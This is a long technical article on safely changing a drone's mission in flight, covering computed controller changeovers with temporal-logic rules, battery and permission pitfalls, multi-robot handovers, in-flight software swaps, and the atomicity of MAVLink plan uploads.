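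That harder kind of decision still usually falls to someone on the ground. In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) reviewed research on mission planning for single drones and found plenty on how to reach a given goal but little on whether to give it up or put it off. They also expect one pilot to be responsible for several cargo drones, for economic reasons. An order may then wait while the pilot deals with another aircraft, and the picture ages during that wait just as it does while the pilot thinks. They want aircraft to make more of these decisions on board, though they argue from example missions and do not measure the delays.

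### Tasks and permissions left over from the old mission

Nagarajan and colleagues describe each waypoint as a place with a flight behaviour, such as landing or circling, and possibly a task, such as dropping cargo or taking a picture. The mission software moves on to the next waypoint once the drone has completed the behaviour and any task. A new order can easily arrive while the drone is still partway through them.

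Cargo is the most obvious case. If a delivery drone has opened its bay doors but the parcel is still inside, it has to finish the drop or close the doors before it leaves. If it keeps the parcel, it needs more power to fly. If the 900 seconds of battery in the earlier example assumed an empty drone, and the parcel raises power use by a tenth, the 700 seconds of flying would use 770 seconds' worth of battery. The drone would be 50 seconds into its reserve even if it spent no time on the new task.

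A drone's camera or software may also be partway through a task when a new order arrives. The patrol drone that Zudaire and colleagues describe must not connect its red-detection module while the camera is in use. In one AeroDaaS survey, the drone hovers for five seconds at each waypoint. If a new order arrives after two seconds, waiting for the other three usually does little harm, while leaving immediately may mean the drone has to come back later. But if the drone is following someone in danger, a three-second delay might matter. Engineers can write these conditions as transition requirements and have software look for a sequence that satisfies them.

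Permissions can take much longer, and the aircraft has no control over them. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a plan for drones to deliver parts to Hohe See, a wind farm in the German North Sea. Before crossing the wind farm's boundary, a drone must get permission from its operator and choose one of the available routes. If the turbine it is visiting isn't ready to receive it, the drone flies waiting laps.

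Suppose someone redirects the drone to a different turbine. Even if the new turbine is only a few hundred metres from the old one, the drone may need a new route and new permission, and the new turbine has to be made ready. If this takes 120 seconds, the drone uses six times the flying-time margin in the energy example while it waits.

### Insert a waypoint, then resume

A detour is one of the most natural mid-mission updates. The operator or the software adds an urgent waypoint, and the drone flies there before resuming its old plan. The rest of that plan may no longer work, even though nothing in it seems to have changed.

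AeroDaaS has a workflow for changing a drone's goal in flight. A scheduler sends the drone to waypoints from a queue, one at a time. When software analysing the camera images detects something important, it starts a new module that adds high-priority waypoints to the queue. After the drone has dealt with those, the scheduler automatically restores the previous plan.

Astu and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation with a drone surveying three waypoints. After the first waypoint, the drone detected a car and followed it for about 30 metres. When the car left the survey area, the drone resumed its survey and visited the two remaining waypoints.

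The same sequence could lose the drone in the energy example. Suppose it is 4 kilometres out, as before, and has 200 seconds of survey work left there. It could finish the survey and fly home with 300 seconds of battery, well above its 180-second reserve. The detour also passes its own check, because the drone could fly 2 kilometres further out, work for 20 seconds and go straight home with the reserve intact. But it cannot do both:

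| Step | Seconds used | Battery left |
|---|---|---|
| Order arrives | – | 900 |
| Fly 2 km out to the urgent waypoint | 100 | 800 |
| Carry out the urgent task | 20 | 780 |
| Fly 2 km back to the survey area | 200 | 580 |
| Finish the survey | 200 | 380 |
| Fly 4 km home | 400 | −20 |

Suppose a drone leaves a survey for another task and returns to the survey area with just enough battery to fly home with its reserve. It should skip the remaining waypoints, but a scheduler that simply restores the old plan will send it to them, and the battery will run out 200 metres from home.

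The return to the old route can also cause problems. Even if someone checked the old route and the leg out to the urgent waypoint for hills and masts, they may not have checked the leg from the end of the detour to the next old waypoint. In the car-following case, nobody could have checked that leg in advance, because its starting point depended on where the car went. Permission for the old route may also have expired during the detour.

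A detour can change the order of the remaining waypoints. The scheduler that Astu and colleagues tested picks the nearest waypoint next, which cut 22 metres from the distance flown in one simulated survey. After a detour, the nearest waypoint may not be the one the drone was heading for. The order hardly matters for a set of photographs, but it does if the drone has to inspect a landing site before delivering something there.

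Astu and colleagues do not describe a check of return energy or clearance before the drone resumes. Developers could add one, since AeroDaaS accepts other schedulers, and Astu and colleagues require a scheduler to work within the limits of the battery. Their tests would not have exposed the problem. Most of the drones flew at 1.5 metres a second or less, and a drone braking from that speed at 3 metres per second squared stops in less than 40 centimetres. The surveys covered areas 10 or 20 metres across, so the drones were never far from home.

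AeroDaaS also has an abort workflow that clears the whole queue, so the drone does not go back to an old mission it may no longer be able to complete. In an outdoor test, a small drone found a person in a hazard vest at its second search waypoint, dropped the rest of the search and followed the person for six minutes. However, clearing the queue also removes any final waypoint at home, so the new mission has to include its own way back.

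### Why not just hover?

Having the drone stop and hover until everything is ready is often sensible. Nagarajan and colleagues note that an aircraft receiving a new mission in flight needs some programmed waiting behaviour, and AeroDaaS pauses a mission by making the drone hover. Hovering at least keeps the drone from moving further from the position shown on the operator's screen.

Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so they have to circle while they wait for a new plan. An aircraft with a 159-metre turn radius needs a circle 318 metres across. Each lap is about a kilometre long and takes 33 seconds at about 30 metres per second. When the new plan is ready, the aircraft may be pointing the wrong way and have to fly half a lap before it can leave.

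Hovering also uses energy without bringing the drone closer to its goal or to home. If hovering draws about as much power as cruising, 20 seconds of hovering while the operator decides leaves the drone in the energy example no time for the task. After 320 seconds, it has to go home whatever the operator decides.

A hovering drone does not stay completely still either. dipul's *Volume planner instructions*, for a German government tool that calculates safety margins, include a setting for how far a drone may drift while hovering. FOCA allows 3 metres for this drift and another 3 for satellite positioning error. These allowances apply only when the drone can determine its position, but the Thames Valley Police drone had no GPS signal, and the wind carried it away.

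The most serious problem is that the drone may already be somewhere it should not be. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a cargo drone whose route crosses a motorway. After an accident on the road, rescue helicopters may need the airspace above it. If the authorities close that airspace while the drone is there, hovering keeps the drone in the helicopters' way. It has to leave first, even if nobody has decided where it should go next.

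In the wind farm plan, a drone without permission to enter flies waiting laps on a route that the planners set in advance. It still needs enough battery for those laps. At 33 seconds a lap, three laps would take about 100 seconds, as long as the whole outbound flight in the energy example.

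## How can a safe changeover be computed?

Waiting in the air gives people time to prepare a new mission, but someone still has to work out how the drone gets from the old one to the new one. For the patrol drone, that means deciding when to stop patrolling, turn the camera downwards, load the red-detection module and begin the search. A person could write these steps by hand, but the drone keeps flying in the meantime, so the steps would have to suit wherever it is and whatever it is doing when it receives them.

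Zudaire and colleagues use software to compute the changeover. Their method, dynamic controller update, takes the old mission, the new mission and the operator's transition requirements, and either computes a changeover that satisfies them all or finds that none exists. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (Nahabedian, Braberman, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2018) had already described the general method for programs that must keep running while people change them. That version handled only rules about what must never happen. Drone missions also need rules about what must keep happening, such as visits to a patrol point, so Zudaire's team extended the method to cover these.

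### Missions as automata and rules

The controller in this method is a program that works above the autopilot and decides what the drone does next, such as which area to visit or when to release a parcel.

Zudaire and colleagues represent the controller as an automaton, a set of states and the events that lead from one state to another. They divide the map into cells. If the drone is at cell 2, the event "go to 3" puts it in the state of flying to cell 3, and "arrived at 3" puts it in the state of being there. The software controls when the "go" events happen but not when the drone arrives, because that depends on things like the wind.

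They describe the drone's surroundings and equipment in the same way. A gripper, for instance, is either empty or holding a parcel, and "grab" and "release" switch it between these two states. The software then combines these small automata into a large one. One of their examples has 12 cells and three types of parcel, each either on board or not, which already gives 96 combinations of place and load.

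The mission itself is a set of rules, of two kinds. A "never" rule forbids something, such as entering a no-fly zone. An "again and again" rule requires something to keep happening, such as visits to both ends of a patrol. Engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

- *□¬(in the no-fly zone)*: at all times, the drone is not in the no-fly zone.
- *□◇(at A)*: at all times, there is a later moment when the drone is at A.

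The box means "always", the diamond means "eventually" and the hook means "not". A recording can show the moment a drone breaks a "never" rule, but no recording can show that it has broken an "again and again" rule, because it might still go back to A. This difference matters in a changeover because a patrol always has another visit due, so the old mission is never completely finished.

Given the automaton and the rules, the software searches for a controller that works whatever the surroundings do. The controller must never get stuck, and it must not depend on preventing an event it doesn't control. For rules of these two kinds, computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model. But the model can grow very quickly. For example, adding a fourth type of parcel would double the number of combinations from 96 to 192.

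### The four events of a changeover

Zudaire and colleagues break a changeover into four events:

- **hotSwap**: the new controller replaces the old one and starts giving the commands.
- **stopOld**: the old mission's rules stop applying.
- **reconfig**: the drone's software changes, for example by loading a new image-processing module or a new division of the map into cells.
- **startNew**: the new mission's rules start to apply.

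The new controller cannot control when hotSwap happens, so it must be able to take over whatever the drone is doing at the time. After that, it controls when the other three events happen and in what order, within the transition requirements. The new controller can therefore be flying the drone for some time while the old mission's rules still apply.

In the missing-person scenario, the computed changeover stops the patrol, turns the camera downwards, switches it to high resolution and sets the new height. It then makes sure the camera is not in use and connects the red-detection module. The search starts once the drone reaches the lower height.

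A solution has to meet four conditions, in addition to never getting stuck:

1. The drone keeps every "never" rule of the old mission until stopOld.
2. It satisfies the transition requirements throughout.
3. It follows all the new mission's rules from startNew onwards.
4. Once hotSwap has happened, stopOld, reconfig and startNew all happen eventually.

Without the last condition, a controller could simply fly the old mission for ever.

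This list leaves out the old mission's "again and again" rules, which lapse as soon as the new controller takes over. If they stayed in force, a drone with a delivery outstanding could never abandon it, even in an emergency. This means a changeover can leave a parcel undelivered without breaking any rule. An operator who wants the drone to finish its deliveries first has to specify this in a transition requirement.

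### Why it has to work from every state

While the software on the ground computes a changeover, the drone continues its old mission. The software cannot predict which state the drone will be in when the new controller takes over, so it computes a way into the new mission from every state the old controller could be in.

It also produces a table that must match every state of the old controller to a starting state for the new one. When the new controller has reached the aircraft, a program on the onboard computer reads the old controller's current state, looks up the matching state and swaps the controllers in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

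Starting the changeover from the onboard state at the moment of the swap removes much of the problem with late orders, since the operator may have planned the new mission using a picture that was 11 seconds old. It does not help when the model lacks information, such as the presence of a person who has walked into the landing area.

### Parcels already on board

A delivery example shows how much the timing of a changeover matters. A drone carries parcels between locations A, B and C. It takes parcel 1 from A, collects parcel 3 at B, drops both at C, and takes parcel 2 from C back to A. It must never fly empty, because it needs a minimum weight. During a flight, the operator adds location D and changes the parcels' destinations.

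Suppose the software starts computing while the drone is flying from B to C with parcels 1 and 3. What happens next depends on whether the software finishes before the drone reaches C.

| New controller takes over | Parcels on board | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| After C, on the way to A | 2 | The new rules start at once, and the drone continues with parcel 2 |
| Before C | 1 and 3 | The new rules start at once. C is no longer the right place for parcels 1 and 3, so the drone keeps them and picks up parcel 2 as well |
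| Before C, with an extra rule against carrying three parcels | 1 and 3 | The old rules stay in force while the drone drops parcels 1 and 3 at C and picks up parcel 2. Then the new rules start, and it flies to B instead of A |

The same computed controller produces the first two results. Whether parcels 1 and 3 stay at C or leave again depends on a difference of a few seconds.

The new mission's ban on carrying three parcels keeps the drone on the old mission for longer. If the new rules started before C, picking up parcel 2 would immediately break one of them. An operator who ordered the change and then watched the drone drop two parcels under the old rules could easily think the order had failed.

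Zudaire and colleagues then make the example harder. D now lies outside the drone's map, and a new type of parcel needs its own gripper software. The drone has to switch to a new map in flight. The two maps share only some cells, so reconfig can happen only when the drone is in a shared cell. In their example, the drone flies on to C, which is on both maps, loads the new module there and then sets off for D.

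In a simplified version, one cell on the old map becomes two smaller cells on the new one. The old controller records only that the drone is in the large cell, so the changeover has to work whichever small cell the drone is in.

### When the two missions have nothing in common

The parcel example uses a standard transition requirement:

*□(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted)*

The symbol ∨ means "or". The formula means that at all times either the old mission has not stopped or the new one has started, so the drone is always under at least one set of rules. This condition is sometimes impossible to satisfy, even though it seems like one every changeover should meet.

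Imagine a drone patrolling an area of six cells:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom | 4 | 5 |

The drone repeatedly visits cells 0 and 4, and the right-hand column is a no-fly zone so that people or other vehicles can work there. The operator now wants it to patrol cells 3 and 5, and moves the no-fly zone to the left-hand column. Under the standard requirement, the new rules have to start before the old ones stop, so at some point both no-fly zones apply. Together they cover every cell, so the software finds no solution.

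The operator could delete the transition requirement. But then, between stopOld and startNew, the drone would be under no rules at all, and the software could have it do anything as long as it started the new mission eventually. Zudaire and colleagues instead write a rule for the gap:

*□(OldStopped ⇒ ((At 4 ∨ At 5) W NewStarted))*

The arrow means "if … then" and W means "until". Once the old mission has stopped, the drone must stay in cell 4 or cell 5 until the new mission has started. So a drone in cell 0 has to fly down the left-hand column under its old rules. It stops the old mission in cell 4, crosses to cell 5 and starts the new mission there. W alone would let the drone stay in those two cells forever, but the condition that startNew must eventually happen rules this out.

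The formula restricts only the drone's behaviour, not where people are. Someone working in cell 5 is in a protected area until stopOld, but the drone may be overhead a few seconds later. A real operator would have to clear cell 5 before the changeover and keep people out of cell 4 until the drone had left.

The definition of "at" also has to count a moving drone as being somewhere. In the parcel example, the drone stops being "at" a cell as soon as it starts to leave, and it is not "at" the next one until it arrives. Under that definition, the drone in this example would not be "at" any cell while it crossed between columns, so the software could declare startNew and stopOld halfway from cell 0 to cell 1. That would satisfy both no-fly rules, the standard requirement and the special formula, although the drone would cross at the top of the area, which the operator meant to forbid. Zudaire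 and colleagues say only that this example needs "appropriately defined" terms.

### How long it took, and what the aircraft did

Zudaire and colleagues tried the method on four mission changes, computing the plans on an ordinary laptop on the ground. The last column shows how far a drone would fly during the computation at 15 metres a second, the speed used in earlier examples. The team's aircraft may have flown at a different speed.

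| Change | Aircraft | Map cells | Original plan | Changeover plan | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol areas and no-fly zones | Real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s | 111 m |
| Half the mapping area | Simulated aeroplane | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s | 27 m |
| Fire lookout to closer inspection | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s | 552 m |
| Patrol to search | Real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s | 225 m |

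The new patrol was a larger version of the six-cell example, flown at a height of 1.5 metres over cells 10 metres across. The drone was inside the new no-fly zone when the old mission stopped, and the new mission started much later, once the drone had left that zone. During the gap, the transition requirement kept the drone away from two areas with obstacles but let it fly through both the old and new no-fly zones. This requirement is considerably looser than confining the drone to two cells, and it would be a poor rule if people were working there.

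The mapping aeroplane's controller used a small module to check whether the next cell was in the area to map. The changeover replaced this module with one for half the area. The transition requirement forbade the swap while a request was awaiting a reply, so that the controller would not be left waiting for a module that had been removed.

The fire-lookout drone received its new controller just after it had set off for another cell. The old mission stopped immediately. The new one could not start until the drone had reset its list of cells, or it might have skipped part of the area. The drone could not reset the list while moving, so it flew on to the cell, reset the list, started the new mission and loaded the new module. Before loading the module, it also made a full turn on the spot, which was part of the old lookout task. No rule forbade this unnecessary turn, and the method does not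 look for the quickest changeover, which could matter for a drone with 20 seconds of battery to spare.

The patrol drone could do nothing between the two missions except change height. Zudaire and colleagues' transition requirement for this flight deals with height, and the camera rule appears only in their opening scenario.

Computing a changeover took between about 4 and 120 times as long as computing the original plan. The smallest map took eight times as long as the mapping mission with 1,251 cells, so the number of cells does not determine the computing time. In the two simulations, the controller requested one cell at a time instead of tracking them all, which made large maps manageable. The fire-lookout change was still slow, possibly because it had the most transition requirements and more equipment to account for.

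Flying 552 metres during the computation is not dangerous in itself, because the old mission's rules still apply and the new controller can take over from any state. But the computation takes 36.8 seconds, which is longer than the whole time available for the new task in the earlier battery example, though a faster laptop would shorten it.

It would not shorten the time a person needs to describe the new mission. The system has an interactive map for choosing areas and generates some of the code, but the user still has to edit automata and formulas in a text editor, and sometimes write new software, while the drone is flying. Zudaire and colleagues do not report how long these steps took. Someone who is not an expert in temporal logic could easily need more time than the flight lasts.

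### What the guarantee depends on

The method guarantees that the computed changeover satisfies the written rules in the model, but not that the model matches the drone or that the rules are what the operator meant.

For example, the fire-lookout drone had to reach its next cell before it could start the new mission, and the model included the assumption that it would get there eventually. A strong headwind or a failing motor could prevent that. The model also leaves out momentum and battery level, so a changeover that is correct as a sequence of cells may still require a turn that the aircraft cannot make or a route that it doesn't have the energy to fly.

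Engineers can add such things to the model, but doing it correctly is hard. *Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (2020) gives the example of a survey drone that can receive warnings about a low or critical battery. The software could find no controller that guaranteed the drone would eventually land, because the model allowed an endless stream of warnings to keep the drone from doing anything else. Real batteries don't behave like that, so a designer would add an assumption to rule it out. But a careless assumption can let the software produce a controller that lands the drone only when the battery is critical and never completes the survey.

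Zudaire and colleagues partly address the problem of bad models with a fallback controller prepared in advance. The onboard computer switches to it if an event arrives that the active controller has no response to in its current state. This catches surprises that appear as unexpected events, but a motor that gradually loses power may not produce an event.

The rules can also be wrong, even when experts write them. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give an example of an office robot that has to stay off an epoxy floor. Their formula puts "not" before "always" instead of after it. As printed, it only requires the robot to be off the epoxy floor at least once, so the robot could otherwise drive across it freely. A planning program would follow that formula exactly. The mistake is harmless in a textbook example, but an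 operator writing a transition requirement during a search has less time to notice one.

Tumova and colleagues also list perfect models of the robot and its surroundings among the assumptions that do not hold in practice. The method is still useful. In the patrol example, the software found a conflict between two no-fly zones before the drone had moved. An operator drawing a new route by hand might not have discovered the conflict until the drone was in the air.

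### Changing several robots at once

The guarantee covers one aircraft. If two drones exchange patrol areas, each could follow a correct changeover and still meet the other halfway.

*Assured Mission Adaptation of Multi-Robot Systems* (Romeiro de Moraes, 2025) studies this problem for teams, using ground robots in a simulated hospital. When a robot carrying a medical sample to a laboratory can no longer navigate, another robot has to collect the sample and deliver it. A robot may normally open its drawer only beside a nurse or in the laboratory, so the handover needs an exception, which has the same role as a transition requirement.

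Before any change, the system brings the robots involved to a passive and consistent state. Passive means that they are not carrying out tasks and their motors are off or in a safe position. Consistent means that everything the change requires is already true, for example that the sample is in the drawer. If the robots do not reach this state in time, the system cancels the change.

In 50 simulated runs, the system succeeded 46 times and a simpler method 25 times, but this comparison overstates the system's advantage. Both methods succeeded in all 25 runs where the robot failed before collecting the sample. In the other 25, the simpler method always failed because it opened the drawer outside the permitted places. It had no exception for the handover, so it was bound to break this rule. The system failed in four of these runs because the handover took more than ten minutes. The experiment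 shows that a changeover needs its own rules, but it provides little evidence of how much the rest of the system adds.

Romeiro de Moraes also tested the runtime checks for broken rules by replaying 1,000 recordings in which a robot broke a rule. The checks missed the violation in 227 of them, in large part because they ran only twice a second and could miss a sensor error that lasted a tenth of a second. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres between checks at that rate.

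Stopping a robot is also easier on a hospital floor than in the air. For a team of drones, "passive" would have to mean flying in a holding pattern with enough space between the drones.

### Exchanging the software itself

Zudaire and colleagues treat reconfig as instantaneous, mainly to keep the method simple. This is nearly true when replacing a piece of code. *LITHE* (Lim and Clites, 2026) describes a way to replace a robot's control program without interrupting a loop that runs 1,000 times a second. One processor core loads the new program while another keeps running the old one. At the end of each cycle, the second core checks whether the new program is ready. If so, it replaces the stored memory address of the old program with that of the new one, which takes a single processor instruction.

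Equipment takes longer to switch over than code. In the fire-lookout simulation, loading the new module also started the servo, a small motor that turned the camera downwards. The model treated all of this as instantaneous, and it allowed reconfig only after the new mission had started. Nothing in the model therefore made the drone wait for the camera to finish turning before it moved on. An engineer could fix this by adding a "camera in position" event and requiring it before the first photograph.

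Even a well-timed swap can destabilize the aircraft if the new program steers differently. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) points out that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable by itself. Its method allows an update only while a mathematical condition holds, and a looser condition requires gentler new controllers. Zudaire and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because their new controllers choose destinations and leave the steering to the same autopilot.

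Someone also has to decide which new program the aircraft should accept. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) separates this decision from the swap and proposes checks on which version may take over, when it may do so and when the robot should go back to the old one. Two versions of a program cannot control the same motor at once, whereas a website can try out a new version on a few visitors while the rest use the old one.

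Several companies have switched mission software on aircraft in flight. GA-ASI (2025) says it switched an MQ-20 between autonomy programs over a satellite link during tests in February 2025. In another test, an MQ-20 switched from software provided by the US government to Shield AI's Hivemind program. According to GA-ASI, the switch affected neither the aircraft's stability nor its mission.

The YFQ-44A flight mentioned earlier took place on 24 February 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that the aircraft flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and ran a series of tests. Anduril's own Lattice software then took over and repeated them. Taylor's (2026) *Mission autonomy software flown on autonomous testbed by Northrop Grumman, Shield AI* reports that in March 2026 Northrop Grumman announced a similar switch on its Talon IQ test aircraft,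 from Hivemind back to the company's own Prism software.

The YFQ-44A keeps its flight software separate from its mission software. The flight software handles basic operation and safety, while the mission software determines how to carry out the pilot's directions. The US Air Force has made this separation part of a common standard so that companies can change mission software often without risking the aircraft's basic safety. The separation should help with instability caused by changing the steering, but it helps less with conflicts between missions, because an aircraft can fly steadily into a no-fly zone.

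These flights show that the exchange works mechanically, but they were probably easier than the cases that Zudaire and colleagues set out to solve. On the YFQ-44A, one program had finished its tests before the other began, and both had the same tests to fly. The drone carrying two parcels to C had to switch in the middle of a job to a mission that contradicted the old one. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports the company's statement that its part of the February flight included handling mid-mission updates, but does not say what the updates were. None of these announcements mentions transition requirements or a proof that the changeover was safe. The most detailed published flights of a computed changeover are still the ones Zudaire and colleagues made with a small quadcopter, described in their peer-reviewed paper of July 2022.

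## How does a new plan reach the aircraft whole?

Zudaire and colleagues computed their changeovers on a laptop on the ground, so they had to send each new controller over the command link before the drone could use it. An edited route has to be sent the same way. If the link drops during the transfer, the drone could end up with the start of the new plan joined to the end of the old one.

Suppose the old plan passes a hill on the west side in six waypoints, and the new plan passes it on the east. The autopilot overwrites each old waypoint as its replacement arrives, and the link fails after three. Both complete plans were safe, but the drone now holds a mixture of the two that nobody drew or checked. It flies up the east side, then turns towards the old fourth waypoint in the west, with the hill in between.

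Engineers make the replacement of a flight plan atomic, which means it happens completely or not at all. One way is to collect the new plan in spare memory while the aircraft flies the old one, and switch only when every item has arrived. LITHE does much the same with control programs.

### The upload, message by message

MAVLink, the message format common on small drones, has a standard procedure for uploads. In MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, a plan is a numbered list of items, such as waypoints, changes of speed and delays. Each item travels in its own message, with a command number and up to seven values. For a waypoint, the last three values are latitude, longitude and height. An upload of 40 items goes like this:

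1. The ground control station sends the number of items, 40 (MISSION_COUNT).
2. The drone requests item 0 (MISSION_REQUEST_INT).
3. The station sends item 0 (MISSION_ITEM_INT).
4. The drone requests item 1, and the two continue in this way up to item 39.
5. The drone sends an acknowledgement that it has accepted the plan (MISSION_ACK). It makes the new plan current and discards the old one.
6. The station receives the acknowledgement and stores an identifier for the plan that comes with it.

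The station starts the exchange, but the drone requests every item, so it detects any gap in the plan. If an item arrives out of order, the drone drops it and requests the one it expected. A comment in source code from ROS, a widely used set of robot software, describes a case where the autopilot receives one waypoint but its request for the next one fails. The ground software ignores the resulting numbering error and waits for the request to get through.

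Whichever side is waiting for a reply runs a timer and repeats its message if the timer runs out. MAVLink recommends a timeout of 250 milliseconds for plan items and 1.5 seconds for everything else, with up to five repeats. If there is still no reply, the waiting side cancels the upload.

The repeats make an upload much more likely to succeed. Suppose each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, independently of the others. Without repeats, all 80 requests and items would get through in only about one upload in 4,600. With five repeats for each request, only about one upload in 530 would fail. These figures are optimistic because real losses tend to cluster, for example when a drone flies behind a building.

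The drone requests one item at a time, which is slow on a link with a long delay. If a signal takes half a second each way, as in the earlier example, 40 items take 41 seconds even when nothing gets lost. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 615 metres on the old plan in that time. The recommended timer is also too short for such a link, so developers would have to set a longer one. Otherwise the drone would repeat each request at least three times before the first reply could reach it, and if the round trip took more than 1.5 seconds, it would give up before any reply arrived.

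Either side can also end the upload with an error code. A drone without enough storage, for instance, can reject the upload as soon as it receives the item count. The specification requires the drone to keep its old plan unchanged after an error, and includes a warning to developers not to replace a plan until the new one is complete and accepted. But a plan with zero items is valid, and uploading one has the same effect as deleting the mission. A software bug that sent an empty plan could therefore delete the old one without causing an error.

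### Which waypoint comes next

A complete upload still leaves the question of where the drone goes next. PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, answer it differently.

| | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Upload fails partway | Keeps the old plan | May hold a mixture of old and new |
| Upload succeeds during the mission | Appears to drop the old plan at once | Finishes the current waypoint first |
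| Upload succeeds while the mission is paused | Sets the current item to 1 | On resuming, restarts or continues, depending on a setting |

The first row comes from MAVLink's notes on the two autopilots, which describe ArduPilot's differences from the specification as anecdotal. A failed ArduPilot upload could produce the route over the hill. A cautious operator would make the drone hold before uploading, then download and check the plan before resuming.

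There is little evidence on how PX4 handles uploads during a mission. PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* confirms that people can upload missions in flight, but does not specify which item the drone flies next if it is already following a plan. In the forum thread *PX4 how to dynamically reroute flight while in flight?*, one user reports that PX4 abandons the old mission as soon as the new one has uploaded and passed its checks. The user recommends trying this in a simulator, which is sensible for anyone who plans to depend on it.

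Suppose an operator using ArduPilot moves a waypoint to avoid a crane while the drone is already flying towards that waypoint. The upload succeeds, but the drone continues to the waypoint's old position, at the crane. To apply the change sooner, the operator must reset the mission sequence or switch out of automatic mode and back. According to DroneKit-Python, a toolkit for programming drones, a setting called MIS_RESTART then determines whether the drone continues from the current waypoint or restarts the mission.

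Pausing before the upload can also have an unexpected result on PX4. Suppose a survey drone has completed 25 of its 40 waypoints when the operator pauses it, moves waypoint 30 and uploads the edited plan. Since PX4 sets the current item to 1, the drone will apparently repeat the first 25 waypoints unless the operator selects a later one. That could easily use up the battery it needs to get home.

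Selecting a waypoint takes a separate order from uploading a plan, and MAVLink reports the result differently. The drone broadcasts the new item number if the order succeeds and a text warning if it fails. Neither message is tied to the order that caused it, because every station following the mission needs the result. The operator should therefore check the item number before letting the drone continue.

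Renumbering can also make the drone miss a waypoint. If the operator deletes waypoint 5 while an ArduPilot drone is flying to waypoint 12, the old waypoint 13 becomes number 12. If the autopilot then goes on to number 13, it flies to the old waypoint 14 and skips the old waypoint 13, which the operator wanted to keep. MAVLink's notes do not cover this case, so it needs testing.

Even an acknowledged plan may not do everything the operator expects. ArduPilot accepts mission items that the vehicle type does not support, then skips them during the flight. It also rounds some values, so the plan on board may differ slightly from the copy on the ground.

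### One plan on the screen, three uploads

MAVLink sends a flight plan in three parts: the mission (the route), the geofence (a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross) and the rally points (emergency landing places it can return to instead of its launch point). Operators tend to think of these as one plan, but ArduPilot's *Mission Upload / Download* explains that its autopilot uploads and clears each part independently.

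Each upload could therefore be atomic and the drone could still end up with only part of the new plan. Suppose an operator moves a survey to the next valley, and the link fails after the new mission has arrived but before the new rally points have. The drone now has a route in one valley and return points in another, possibly with a ridge between them. The Predator pilot who changed areas without raising the lost-link altitude left his aircraft with a similar mismatch.

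Uploading the parts in a careful order can reduce this risk. The operator could first send a geofence that covers both valleys, along with rally points that are safe to reach from either, then the mission, and finally the smaller geofence for the new valley. If the link failed between any two uploads, the parts on board would still work together. This order is inferred from how the uploads work and does not come from either autopilot's documentation.

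ArduPilot protects the geofence against missing pieces. Each corner of a boundary is sent with the total number of corners, and the autopilot rejects a boundary that ends early. But a ground station that uses the older version of MAVLink can silently erase the geofence with a clear command, even though it cannot upload one.

### Why neither side can be certain

If the drone's final acknowledgement gets lost, the station has no confirmation that the new plan arrived, even though the drone has already discarded the old one. The station could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but that message could also get lost, leaving the drone without confirmation that its acknowledgement arrived.

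Adding more messages cannot solve this. Computer scientists explain why with the two generals problem, in which two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy army will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by sending messengers through enemy territory, and any messenger may be captured.

Suppose that some fixed exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one that works. The general who sends the last messenger cannot tell whether he arrives, so that general has to attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the messenger never arrives, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. But if both attack with or without the last message, they don't need it, and a shorter exchange would have worked. This contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.

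The drone's situation is easier in practice, because only the drone has to change what it is doing. Under MAVLink, the drone treats the upload as complete once it has accepted the plan, whether or not the acknowledgement reaches the ground. If the acknowledgement is lost, only the operator may be unsure which plan the drone has, and they can find out later.

The autopilot generates a new plan identifier whenever it receives a new mission, geofence or set of rally points, and repeats all three identifiers in its regular status messages. If the acknowledgement is lost, the next status message that gets through still shows that the plan has changed. With the same one-in-ten chance of loss, the chance of missing five status messages in a row is one in 100,000.

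Each autopilot's developers can choose how to generate the identifier, so a station that missed the acknowledgement may not be able to tell whether the identifier belongs to the plan it has just sent or to one from another station. In that case, the station has to download the plan and compare it with its own, allowing for ArduPilot's rounding. A checksum, a short number that both sides calculate from the plan's contents, would avoid the download. MAVLink allows autopilots to use one as the identifier but does not require it. An identifier of 0 can mean either that there is no plan on board or that the autopilot doesn't support identifiers.

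### If the link fails partway

A confirmation step adds another point at which the link can fail. In the table below, the station uploads a draft plan, the operator confirms it, and the aircraft adopts it and sends an acknowledgement. MAVLink's basic upload has no pause for confirmation, because the drone adopts the plan as soon as it accepts the upload. Developers would have to add one, for example by storing the draft on a mission computer.

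| When the link fails | Plan the aircraft should fly | What the operator's screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| During the upload | The old plan. It discards the partial draft | "Upload incomplete", with the old plan active at last contact |
| After the upload, before the operator confirms | The old plan. It keeps the draft but does not start it | "New plan on board, not active", with confirmation unavailable until the link returns |
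| After the operator confirms, before the acknowledgement arrives | The new plan if the confirmation reached it, otherwise the old one | "Active plan unknown", with both routes and the time of last contact |
| During the changeover | The rest of the changeover, then the new plan | "Changeover in progress at last contact", with the last confirmed stage and an estimated position |

Only the aircraft's behaviour in the first row comes from MAVLink's specification. The rest is inferred and covers only short interruptions, because the lost-link procedure eventually takes over if the link stays down.

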